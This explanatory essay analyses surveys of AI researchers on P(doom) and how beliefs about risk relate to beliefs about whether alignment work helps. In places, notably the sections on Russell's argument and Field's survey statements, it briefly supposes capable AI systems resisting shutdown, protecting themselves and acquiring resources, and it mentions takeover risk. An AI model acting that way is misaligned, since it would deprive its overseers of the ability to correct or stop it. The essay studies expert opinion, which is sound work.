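# Do experts who rate AI risk high think alignment can be solved? How the two beliefs are related

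## Two beliefs about AI risk and the ways they can be connected

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, and the research field that works on it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, defines the challenge slightly more ambitiously, as ensuring that AI systems "reliably pursue human values and interests". The fear that motivates the field is that people might be unable to stop a system much more capable than they are if it pursued something its makers never wanted.

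People who follow AI often express how seriously they take that fear as P(doom), their probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent loss, such as humanity losing control of its future. The term started as insider shorthand on internet forums and reached newspapers in 2023. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists guesses from 0% (Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist) through about 50% (the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy).

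P(doom) does not measure whether someone believes that work on alignment does any good. A high P(doom) could be a reason to work on alignment or a reason to give up, since someone at 95% may have concluded that no research will help. Someone at 2% may think the danger was never real, or may think it is serious but under control. How experts' estimates of the risk relate to their beliefs about whether the work helps is an open question.

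### Severity, difficulty, tractability and efficacy

*Severity* is how likely, and how bad, a person judges a catastrophe from AI to be. The usual measure, P(doom), is rather loosely defined. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, notes that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the chance that AI kills everyone at any point in the future, while other people include nuclear war and climate change. Survey questions differ in similar ways, so figures from differently worded questions may not be comparable.

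*Alignment difficulty* is how much work it would take to make highly capable AI systems reliably do what people intend. Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, illustrates the range of opinion with a chart that compares the problem to building the steam engine, to the Apollo programme, and to solving P versus NP, a famous open question in computer science.

*Tractability* is how much a given amount of additional work would reduce the risk. *Current efficacy* is how well today's safety methods work, or are on course to work. The two are easy to confuse because good results from these methods make people more hopeful about future ones. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, distinguished them in the title and subtitle of an essay: *Alignment is not solved* (2026), "But it increasingly looks solvable". *No, alignment isn't solved*, a Transformer news article about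 the field's growing optimism, quotes him making the same distinction: "Just because a problem is solvable, this doesn't mean it's solved."

Efficacy can also improve without severity falling. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes models that become better aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes that greater capability brings. Someone who believes this can be encouraged by new alignment results and still grow more worried each year.

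### One expert, three numbers

Suppose an expert, Maya, thinks AI would have a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody did any further safety work. This is her *no-effort risk*. But companies and universities are already doing safety research, and given the work she expects to happen, she puts the risk at 25%. This is her *residual risk*, and it is probably what she would say if someone asked for her P(doom). With twice as much work as she expects, she thinks the risk would be 20%.

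Tractability concerns the gaps between these numbers. The safety work Maya expects lowers the risk by 15 percentage points, and the same amount of work again lowers it by only 5 more. How much safety work helps therefore depends on whether we mean the whole effort or an addition to it. A person deciding whether to join the field mostly needs to know how much additional work would help.

It is often handier to speak of the *avoidable share*, the fraction of the risk that a stated effort would remove, in the judgement of the person asked:

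$$\text{avoidable share} = \frac{\text{risk before} - \text{risk after}}{\text{risk before}}$$

By Maya's estimates, the work she expects would cut the risk from 40% with no work to 25%, a relative reduction of (40 − 25)/40, or 37.5%. Doubling that work would cut the remaining risk from 25% to 20%, a relative reduction of (25 − 20)/25, or 20%. Neither figure means much without its starting point and the amount of work involved.

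Most P(doom) figures are residual risks, though people seldom say so. The philosopher Toby Ord did explain that the estimates in his book *The Precipice* already allow for humanity responding to the danger, and that they would have been substantially higher if he had assumed business as usual. Two people can therefore agree on every technical point and still give different P(doom)s because only one of them expects governments to act.

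*Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* (2025) makes this complaint. Yudkowsky wants people to stop using the term p(doom), partly because "you want action-conditional doom" (the risk given a particular course of action) and partly because people with the same number may have very different pictures of what is going on. He would rather ask for the minimum policy that would prevent extinction. Some commenters replied that this treats prevention as all or nothing, when any policy leaves some probability of disaster. That seems right to me as a matter of arithmetic, since none of Maya's three risk figures, one for each level of effort, is zero.

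Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, has published estimates in roughly this form. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% if strong international cooperation allows about ten years for safety work, and at 75% if there is almost no dedicated effort. The scenarios also differ in political will and available time, so the 68-point gap does not measure the effect of more researchers alone. Still, one person's estimates cover most of the range over which the well-known figures disagree.

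### Four combinations

Severity and tractability can combine in four ways that matter here. The numbers in the table are invented, and Maya's are in the top row.

| View | Risk with no further safety work | Risk with the work expected | Risk with twice that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| High and tractable | 40% | 25% | 20% |
| High and futile | 92% | 90% | 89% |
| Low because easily solved | 30% | 2% | 1% |
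| Low because the danger is not real | 2% | 2% | 2% |

A survey that asks only for P(doom) records only the middle column of figures. In that column, the person who thinks alignment is easy and the person who thinks the danger is imaginary both answer 2%, so the results cannot distinguish them. If every safety team closed tomorrow, the first person would raise their estimate to 30%, while the second would stay at 2%.

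Adrià Garriga-Alonso holds the "easily solved" view. He quit his AI safety job because, as he told Transformer, there was "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work when current strategies would be enough. His claim is about additional work, and he has also written that the situation would be terrible if everyone doing the existing work quit at once.

Asking for the no-effort risk as well would separate many of these people, but not all. Companies want products that do what customers ask, so ordinary engineering that nobody calls safety work may produce some alignment. Someone who expects that to be enough will also give a low no-effort risk, and only asking for her reasons will distinguish her from someone who sees no danger. The same problem arises in *The Economics of p(doom)*, which builds P(doom) from four component probabilities, because a low total doesn't show which component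 made it low.

The two low-risk views, that AI isn't dangerous and that it's easy to control, may also be less distinct in people's minds than in a table. In Field's survey, experts who agreed that "Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives" tended also to agree that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, and that talk of catastrophic risk is overstated. The statement about tools is a reason to think there is no danger, while the one about the off switch is a reason to think any danger is easy to deal with. Someone can consistently believe both, since a program with no drives of its own has no reason to resist being switched off. But because experts who agree with one tend to agree with the other, the two views can appear in a survey as a single attitude.

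### Hard problems and hopeless ones

Alignment difficulty is the total amount of work a solution needs, while tractability is how much the next bit of work achieves. A problem can be extremely hard and still tractable, like the Apollo programme, which succeeded with enough money and engineers. A problem can also be so easy that other people will solve it without a newcomer's help, which makes it a poor choice of career.

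Greenblatt's view resembles the Apollo case, since he thinks the risk is "very elastic to how much people try". A gloomier possibility is that effort helps little until it reaches a threshold. If alignment needs ten times the work anyone will do, doubling the effort may barely reduce the risk, even though the problem is solvable.

Solving the technical problem is also not the same as removing the risk. Bensinger (2021), in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, asked people working on long-term AI risk how likely it was that the future would fall drastically short of its potential because humanity had not done enough technical research on AI safety. He separately asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. To illustrate "enough" research, he suggested imagining ten thousand top researchers working together for 200 subjective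 years before AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that roughly matches people in all areas) arrives.

One respondent answered 20% to the question about research and 90% to the question about AI systems, explaining that enough technical research is "necessary but not sufficient". Another, who answered 26% and 66%, explained the difference by saying that the builders might apply a solution badly or ignore it, that using it might put them at a competitive disadvantage, or that a solution might be impossible. These people could think technical research very productive and still expect most of the danger to remain.

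The hypothetical research effort in Bensinger's question comes to two million researcher-years, so the question measures how much risk a very large programme would remove. That is useful to know, but it gives little evidence about what a few hundred extra researchers would do.

### Why some correlation is unavoidable

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes P(doom) as a subjective assessment that draws on several factors, including how soon powerful AI will arrive, how well governments will cope, and how hard alignment is. On this description, a person's P(doom) depends partly on their belief about alignment difficulty. Suppose two people both expect powerful AI, and both think a misaligned system would have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. One thinks alignment has an 80% chance of failing, and the other thinks 10%. Their P(doom)s are 40% and 5%, and their different estimates of alignment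 failure are enough to explain the gap without any appeal to psychology.

A correlation coefficient, written *r*, measures this kind of association. On a graph where each dot is a person, with one belief on the horizontal axis and the other on the vertical axis, *r* describes how closely the dots follow a straight line. It ranges from −1 to +1. At +1 the dots lie exactly on a rising line, at −1 they lie exactly on a falling line, and at 0 a straight line does not help predict one belief from the other.

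Field found a correlation of *r* = −0.23 between familiarity with "instrumental convergence" (the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation) and agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated. Experts who knew the idea better tended to be somewhat less dismissive of these risks. Squaring the coefficient shows that a linear relationship accounts for about 5% of the variation in either answer, so familiarity with the idea is a poor predictor of any one expert's opinion.

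Arithmetic alone can produce a large correlation. Suppose that people's no-effort risks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, that their avoidable shares are too, and that the two beliefs are unrelated. Each person's residual risk is the no-effort risk multiplied by the share that work won't remove. The correlation between avoidable share and residual risk is then about −0.65, nearly three times the size of Field's figure. In this population, people who think the work is more effective tend to give lower P(doom)s only because they have already subtracted what they expect it to achieve.

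If we measure tractability in percentage points of risk removed, its correlation with no-effort risk is about +0.65 for the same imaginary people. Someone who puts the risk at 3% can't believe that research will remove 10 points of it, while someone at 80% can. The choice of measure alone can therefore flip the sign of the correlation. This is a reason to be careful about attributing any such correlation to motivated reasoning (reaching a conclusion partly because one wants it to be true), or multiplying the two beliefs in a cost-effectiveness estimate as if they were independent.

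A coefficient near zero can also mislead, because *r* measures only linear relationships. Suppose five people have P(doom)s of 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 99%, and think that doubling safety work would remove 0%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 0% of the risk, respectively. The correlation is exactly zero, even though the people in the middle see the most use in more work and those at both ends see none. A similar hump is quite plausible for AI risk, because people sincerely hold both the futile view and the not-real view, but only a plot of the individual answers would show it.

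### Comparing people and following one person

All of these correlations are *between-person correlations*, which show whether people who score high on one belief tend to score high or low on the other. They don't show *within-person change*, which is whether one person's two beliefs move together over time. The two relationships can have opposite signs. For example, fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow ones, but almost anyone who speeds up makes more mistakes than they did before.

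The same could easily happen here. Suppose people who think safety work is useful tend to become safety researchers, and then spend their days reading about ways AI could go wrong. Across the profession, those who rate the risk as more severe would also tend to rate it as more tractable. But each researcher might lower her P(doom) whenever a safety method worked better than she had expected. A survey taken on a single day would show the pattern across researchers but not how each one's estimate changes over time.

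One person's change of mind can show how the estimated level of risk limits what alignment work could achieve. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his probability of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%. According to Transformer, the new figure holds even if nobody makes further progress on alignment. On his new estimate, further alignment work could therefore reduce extinction risk by at most 8 percentage points, whereas his old estimate left room for a much larger reduction.

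That need not happen every time a P(doom) drops. Ord, writing about climate change, separates risks that fell because people acted, such as by cutting emissions, from risks that turned out to have been lower all along, such as when evidence shows that the temperature responds less strongly to emissions than scientists had feared. If Maya goes from 25% to 15% because researchers did more than she had expected and it worked, she has grounds to think better of safety work. If her estimate falls because alignment was never as hard as she had supposed, she may reasonably conclude that the next researcher has less left to do.

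## Surveys of AI researchers in general

Most people who publish AI research don't work on safety. Their opinions usefully supplement those of safety specialists, who may have chosen their field because they already thought the danger was serious and the work worthwhile. Much of the evidence about AI researchers in general comes from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research organisation that first surveyed them in 2016.

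*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025), published in a peer-reviewed journal, reports the results of an AI Impacts survey. In October 2023, AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could find who had published at any of six leading AI venues in 2022, offering $50 for about 16 minutes' work. Of the people it reached, 2,778 (15%) responded.

### Four questions about catastrophe

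Everyone estimated how likely it was that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that does every task better and more cheaply than people, would have an extremely bad effect in the long run, such as human extinction. Each person also got one of three more direct questions, chosen at random, about AI causing extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) gives these figures:

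| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad effect of high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same at any time, because humans can't control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers. None of the questions specified how much safety work to assume, so the answers are presumably estimates of the risk that remains after the safety work respondents expect.

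Extinction through loss of control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Yet researchers asked about loss of control (last row) gave a median twice as high as those asked the general question, and a mean 3.2 points higher. With groups of this size, chance alone would produce so large a gap less than one time in a hundred, and the 2022 survey had the same anomaly. Mentioning control seems to have made catastrophe easier to imagine. A researcher's answer of 5% is probably a rough indication of concern, and a different wording could have moved it by several points.

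### Important and hard, but no more valuable to work on

About half of the respondents also read an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which the preprint calls the alignment problem. Russell argues that a system will tend to sacrifice whatever its objective leaves out, often by pushing the omitted variables to extreme values. For example, software that schedules deliveries for speed alone might set deadlines that get cyclists killed. Russell adds that a sufficiently capable system would protect itself and acquire resources, because both help it complete its task.

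In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 54% of respondents called the problem very important or among the most important problems in the field, and 57% thought it harder or much harder than other problems in AI. But only 31% thought it more valuable to work on today than other AI problems, while 39% thought it equally valuable and 30% thought it less valuable.

Low tractability would explain this. If a problem is hard enough, a year spent on it may achieve less than a year spent on something easier, even if a solution would be worth more. But other beliefs would produce the same answers:

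- *It is too early.* The question was about working on the problem "today", and the survey's combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2047. Someone who expected to wait decades could reasonably prefer to study the problem once the systems in question existed. (That forecast had moved 13 years closer since the 2022 survey, so this reason may already have been weakening.)
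- *Others will solve it.* A researcher might expect ordinary product development to deal with the problem.
- *Other problems matter too.* The question about importance didn't ask for a comparison, except in its top category, while the question about value did. Someone who thinks that half a dozen AI problems are very important has no reason to rank this one above the rest.

Most researchers probably don't think safety work is futile. In answer to a separate question, 70% said society should give AI safety research more priority than it gets now, and only 8% said less. People who thought more work would achieve nothing would have little reason to ask for it. But the survey defined safety research broadly, including policy research and making AI systems easier to interpret as well as work on long-term existential risk, so someone could want more of it without thinking that Russell's problem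 can be solved.

In 2016, 49% of respondents supported more safety research. Respondents to the later surveys rated Russell's problem as more important and more difficult than the 2016 respondents had. The median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in every survey. Each survey drew a new sample, so these trends can't show how any one person's beliefs changed in relation to each other.

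### Did the same people answer both sets of questions?

Percentages for the whole sample don't show whether the same people hold both beliefs. If 54% call the problem important and 57% call it hard, the overlap could be anywhere from 11% to 54% of respondents. That means anywhere from about a fifth to all of those who think the problem important could also think it unusually hard. The figures for difficulty and value narrow the range even less, since the share of those who thought the problem more valuable to work on who also thought it harder could be anywhere from none to all.

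The individual answers could show whether the two beliefs are related, because the same people were asked about both. Grace (2025), who leads the survey, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that nearly everyone answered two questions about extinction-like outcomes, and that AI Impacts assigned the other blocks of questions independently at random. So nearly all of the 1,274 people who rated the difficulty of Russell's problem also estimated the chance of an extremely bad outcome. With that many people, a correlation as weak as 0.06 would probably be distinguishable from chance.

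The question about priorities is less useful here. It drew 1,329 answers and the question about the importance of Russell's problem drew 1,322, which add up to almost exactly the 2,650 people who finished the survey. Each person seems to have been asked only one of the two. If so, nobody can use these data to check whether people who find alignment hard also want more safety research.

Grace and colleagues break the answers down by region, seniority and type of employer, but they don't cross-tabulate severity with difficulty or with the value of the work. Anyone could do this, because the anonymised answers are public, and *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes open-source code by Tom Adamczewski that would save much of the labour. The simplest method would be to find the median probability of an extremely bad outcome among people who called the problem "much harder",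 then do the same for each of the other four answers. If the medians rose with difficulty, that would mean severity and difficulty go together.

AI Impacts also ran a survey in 2024, but in October 2025 Grace was still describing its results as "coming soon". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026), which put the extinction question to 241 AI models, still used the 2023 answers to represent human AI researchers. In a newer expert forecast, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. That is a far lower bar than extinction, so the 62% doesn't show that experts have become more worried.

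### The dispute over who answered and what they were asked

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would one day exist, which not every researcher accepts, and Dietterich thought almost any answer to those could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions never specified how extinction would come about.

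If people like Dietterich tended to drop out, the remaining answers would overstate the field's concern. Grace replies that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most recipients wouldn't have known that the survey asked about extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Only about 10% said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how many committed safety advocates could be in the sample. Among people who had thought about the subject only a little or very little, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or disempowerment was still 5%.

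Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 answered nothing. These counts give a rough limit on how much their missing answers could have skewed the results. If all 492 would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, including them would lower the share of people giving it at least 5% from 58% to 49%. That share would no longer be a majority, but the assumption is extreme.

This calculation doesn't cover the much larger number of researchers who never opened the survey. AI Impacts used public information to compare a sample of them with a sample of respondents, and found that researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely as average to take part. This fits what Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, suspected, which was that busy senior people would be missing. However, the highly cited researchers who did respond gave much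 the same answers as everyone else, and 59% of them gave at least 5%.

The reply on participation seems fairly strong, but the objection to the questions themselves is harder to dismiss. Dietterich's complaint doesn't seem to explain the high numbers, since the three direct questions about extinction don't ask anyone to assume high-level machine intelligence, and they produced higher means than the question that does. But van Erven is right that the survey didn't specify a mechanism, and Grace concedes that it isn't clear what kinds of disaster people had in mind. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023) in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly six orders of magnitude lower after seeing examples of low-probability events. Grace doubts that AI researchers would be so easily swayed, and points out that someone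 who meant one in a million would be more likely to enter 0% or 1% than 5%.

If the researchers who didn't respond to a survey tended to think both that the risk is tiny and that alignment is easy, the sample would lack one end of the range. The correlation between perceived severity and difficulty would then probably be weaker among respondents than in the profession as a whole.

### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

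Field did look at how beliefs go together, in a much smaller survey. He emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded, about 10%. Most of the safety researchers came through the Cambridge fellowship that funded the work. Field used a language model to extract objections to AI safety from 42 interviews with AI researchers, and turned the leading ones into nine statements. Respondents rated each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shortens the statements and gives the average rating in each group:

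| Statement | Share of all who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too distant to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that matters | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools with no goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
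| People can always turn off a badly behaved AI | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field describes two clusters of belief. The "controllable tool" view combines the three linked beliefs mentioned earlier, about tools, the off switch and overstated risks, with a wish for AGI sooner. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view expect drives for self-preservation to emerge and think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. These clusters group statements and need not correspond to two separate camps of people. The same statements would still correlate if researchers ranged from unworried to very worried, with most in the middle.

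The safety researchers' averages almost certainly come from only seven people. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, which suggests ten, but ten people choosing whole numbers can't average 1.57. That average fits seven people (11/7), as do the other eight averages in the column. By the same reasoning, the industry column comes from 14 people. The gap between safety researchers and everyone else on whether risks are overstated is large enough to take seriously, but the smaller gap between academics and industry could easily be noise.

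Those seven people scored very low on both the off switch and overstated risk, but they can't fully explain the link between the two. Going by the group averages, they would produce a correlation of only about 0.13 if the two beliefs were unrelated among everyone else. Field's diagram of the clusters shows only correlations of at least 0.25 with *p* below 0.05 (meaning that chance alone would produce one so strong less than 5% of the time), so a link that appears there must come partly from researchers who don't work on safety. The cut-off also means that a missing line isn't evidence of no relation. The correlation of −0.23 between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated would have been too weak to appear.

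People more familiar with safety research also gave more concerned answers to other questions. Among those who knew about "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of those who knew less. But the paper's abstract exaggerates how unfamiliar these ideas are. It gives 21% as the share of experts who "had heard of" instrumental convergence, while the body gives the same figure for those who knew it well or fairly well. Since 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, the other 37% must have known at least a little.

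Field suggests that much of the scepticism comes from not knowing the research. The AI Impacts data show a similar association. The median extinction risk was 9% among people who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines and 5% among those who had thought little. (The AI Impacts paper also reports that 71% of the first group gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, but this looks like an error because it is incompatible with the group's reported median of 5% for that outcome.) But people who are already worried have more reason to read about the danger, so the association doesn't establish that reading causes concern.

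Field's survey also included a small experiment in which respondents read one of four randomly assigned articles and then rated the statements again. Three of the articles were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news story about AI. Respondents' opinions barely changed. This is weak evidence against the idea that hearing the arguments is enough to change minds, but only 87 people completed this part, about 22 per article, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

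### Ease of control is only a proxy for tractability

In Field's data, general AI researchers who think AI is easy to control tend to rate the danger lower. One would expect this, since an estimate of the danger depends partly on how likely control is to fail.

Researchers who rate the risk as more severe do not necessarily rate safety work as less useful. Someone who is sure that the off switch will always work sees little use for more research on control, because it could remove almost no further risk. That person may therefore rate tractability as low as someone who thinks nothing can control a superhuman AI does. Those who reject the statement about the off switch include both people who think control is impossible and people who think another thousand researchers could achieve it, so people who give the same answer can disagree about whether to fund those researchers.

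The statement that safety work often wastes time is closer to a question about tractability, and responses to it don't follow the same pattern. Industry researchers were the most inclined to call the risks overstated but the least inclined to call safety work a waste, slightly less so even than the safety researchers. Field left this statement out of the diagram, which shows only the beliefs with the strongest correlations. This is weak evidence because one group had 14 people and the other had seven, and the statement also covers slowing progress, which is a different complaint. Someone could also value safety work because it makes today's products more reliable, without expecting it to prevent a catastrophe. Neither AI Impacts nor Field asked how much of the risk more safety work would remove, so their surveys can't show whether general researchers think the danger is tractable.

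## Surveys of people who work on AI safety

Only about seven of Field's respondents worked on AI safety, too few to show how beliefs vary within the profession. Several other surveys polled safety researchers directly, but most cover either how large the risk is or how well the research is going, not both. Rob Bensinger's May 2021 survey is an exception, because he asked each person two questions that can roughly stand in for severity and tractability. It predates ChatGPT by a year and a half, so its risk estimates are now mainly of historical interest. The relationship between the answers is more useful, since the later surveys in this section didn't include such a pair of questions.

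### What a vast research effort could achieve

Bensinger's first question (Q1) was about the risk from doing too little technical safety research, compared with an imaginary programme of 10,000 researchers. The second (Q2) was about the risk from AI systems not doing what their deployers intended.

Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sent the questions to about 117 people at OpenAI, MIRI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and a few similar places, and 44 replied. In *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* he published the anonymised answers and left the analysis to others. The calculations below are new and use those answers. One person gave ranges instead of numbers, which leaves 43 usable pairs of answers.

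The average answer was 30% to Q1 and 40% to Q2, and answers to Q2 ranged from 2% to 98%. Answers to the two questions had a correlation of 0.86, which is very high for a survey of opinions. This correlation does not by itself show that the people who worry most about misaligned AI also believe most in research.

But the two questions overlap. Most of the harm that safety research could prevent is harm from AI systems that don't do what people intended, so Q1 is mostly a part of Q2. To see how much of the correlation comes from this, we can work out each person's avoidable share, with Q2 as the risk before the vast effort and Q1 as the reduction:

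$$\text{avoidable share} = \frac{Q_1}{Q_2}, \text{ or 1 if } Q_1 > Q_2$$

If we kept everyone's Q2 answers but assigned the 43 avoidable shares at random, the expected correlation between Q1 and Q2 would still be about 0.86. The overlap is therefore enough to produce the whole correlation, so we can't use the correlation to judge whether worried people have more faith in research.

The avoidable share is more informative because it shows when people who agree about the danger disagree widely about what research could do. Two respondents both answered 30% to Q2, but one answered 25% to Q1 and the other 5%, which gives shares of 0.83 and 0.17. The share is capped at 1 because five people gave a higher answer to Q1 than to Q2. One of them explained that such a huge effort might also fix coordination failures between people, and another was thinking of AI problems other than alignment that have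 technical solutions.

Across the 43 people, the correlation between avoidable share and Q2 is about −0.06, which is close to nothing. With so few people the uncertainty is large, and the data are compatible with anything from about −0.35 to +0.25. The averages within bands of Q2 show something that the correlation misses:

| Answer to Q2 | People | Average Q2 | Average risk left after the vast effort | Average avoidable share |
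|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | 17 | 12% | 2% | 0.85 |
| 25% to under 60% | 14 | 41% | 18% | 0.55 |
| 60% or more | 12 | 79% | 14% | 0.83 |

The least worried and the most worried people both think a vast effort would remove more than four-fifths of the risk, while those in between are more sceptical. This pattern is the reverse of the one in the earlier invented example, where people in the middle saw the most use in more work.

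### How much weight the dip can bear

A difference this large between the middle band and everyone else would arise by chance only about one time in 500, but that figure overstates the evidence because there are many ways to divide 43 people into bands, and some will show a bigger dip than others. It is fairer to use bands drawn for another purpose. Bensinger sorted his respondents' comments into four groups by the higher of each person's two answers, with boundaries at 25%, 50% and 75%. The average shares in those groups are 0.85, 0.55, 0.68 and 0.83, so there is still a dip, but the rise after it is more gradual.

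Some of the dip comes from how people read the questions. Three of the 14 people in the middle band said they would answer differently on another reading. One had put Q2 at 50% but thought 15% more accurate on a narrower interpretation. Another would have given the same answer to both questions if the imaginary researchers had built the first AGI themselves instead of handing a blueprint to builders who might ignore it. The third would have lowered Q2 from 56% to 38% on a literal reading. Substituting those answers moves the first person to the lowest band and raises the middle band's average from 0.55 to 0.63.

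Nine people gave identical answers to both questions, which makes their avoidable share 1. Some of them may think that enough research would remove all the risk, but at least one admitted to not having thought hard about how the questions differed. If we leave out everyone with a share of 1, including the five whose answer to Q1 was higher, the averages in the three bands become 0.74, 0.52 and 0.65. That leaves only six people in the top band, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact pattern across the bands.

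A subtler problem with the ratio is that Q2 is used both to measure how worried people are and as the divisor in the avoidable share. If every respondent believed the effort would remove exactly half of the risk, someone whose Q1 is 20% should write 40% for Q2. If she is a bit careless and writes 50%, her share comes out as 0.4, and if she writes 30%, it comes out as 0.67. Carelessness alone would therefore make worried people look more sceptical about research.

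Careless answers may have been off by a lot, as one respondent warned that a change of mood could easily move the answers by tens of percentage points. If Q2 answers often contained errors that large, the true relation between worry and avoidable share could be somewhat more positive than −0.06. The people who gave the same answer twice complicate this, because their share is 1 however worried they are. The safest reading is that these data show no strong relation in either direction.

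Technical researchers don't appear to have been much more impressed by technical research than strategy and governance researchers were, although people might be expected to think well of their own kind of work. The average share was 0.75 among the 26 respondents who said they had done a lot of technical safety research but not a lot of strategy or governance research, and 0.70 among the ten who had done only strategy or governance research. Ten people is very few for such a comparison.

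### Solvable in principle, neglected in practice

Q1 is about the chance that the future will be ruined because humanity did not do enough research. Someone who answers 98% believes that an enormous effort would solve the problem, but that nobody will make one. The avoidable share of 0.83 among the most worried people is therefore not a sign of optimism.

This matters for the "high and futile" view. A person can be hopeless about AI risk because the problem is too hard for any effort, or because the effort on offer is far too small. Of the 12 people who put Q2 at 60% or more, only two thought that the vast programme would remove less than half of the risk. The other ten seem to belong to the second group, if they were hopeless at all. (MIRI's staff, who are known for their pessimism, supplied five of the 12. Without them the average share in that band is still 0.83.)

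So Bensinger's survey mostly measures alignment difficulty, meaning whether a very large programme could solve the problem. It doesn't measure current efficacy, and it provides little evidence about tractability for someone deciding whether to join the field.

### What one community's work achieves

A second survey came closer to asking about work people actually do. In 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 answered. The survey asked for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, and then for the same probability if one group of people stopped working on AI safety and governance and stopped funding it. The group was everyone aligned with longtermism (the view that improving the long-term future is a major moral priority), effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good) or the rationality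 community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing. At the time, the group included much of the field.

| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Risk as things stood | 23% | 10% |
| Risk if that group did no more work | 32% | 25% |

The mean answers suggest that respondents expected this work to remove 9 percentage points of risk, or 28% of what the risk would have been without it. The same kind of calculation for Bensinger's survey suggests that respondents expected the imaginary programme to remove about three-quarters of the average risk. The comparison is rough because the two surveys defined the risk differently and reached different people. But it is consistent with a community that thought enough effort could largely solve the problem, and that its own effort was a modest part of what was needed.

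The medians seem to show something much more flattering. They fall from 25% to 10%, as if a typical respondent thought that the community's work removed 15 points, or 60% of the risk. But the gap between two medians isn't the median person's gap. Suppose there are only three respondents:

| Person | Risk without the work | Risk with it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11% | 10% | 1 point |
| B | 25% | 24% | 1 point |
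| C | 30% | 9% | 21 points |

The median risk is 25% without the work and 10% with it, a difference of 15 points, yet two of the three people think the work removes only one point. The difference between the medians compares two different people, because the median without the work is B's answer and the median with it is A's. Means avoid this problem if the same people answered both questions, because the difference between the means then equals the mean of the individual differences. Here that is about 8 points, but nearly all of it comes from C, so it doesn't match any one person's view.

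The question measures the perceived effect of a whole community's future work, which is closer to tractability than anything in Bensinger's survey. It still doesn't measure the risk if nobody worked on the problem, because companies, governments and other academics would carry on. It also doesn't show what an additional researcher would achieve. Clarke and colleagues reported averages for the two questions, but not the correlation between the size of the risk and the size of the reduction. Most respondents were presumably judging their own or their friends' work.

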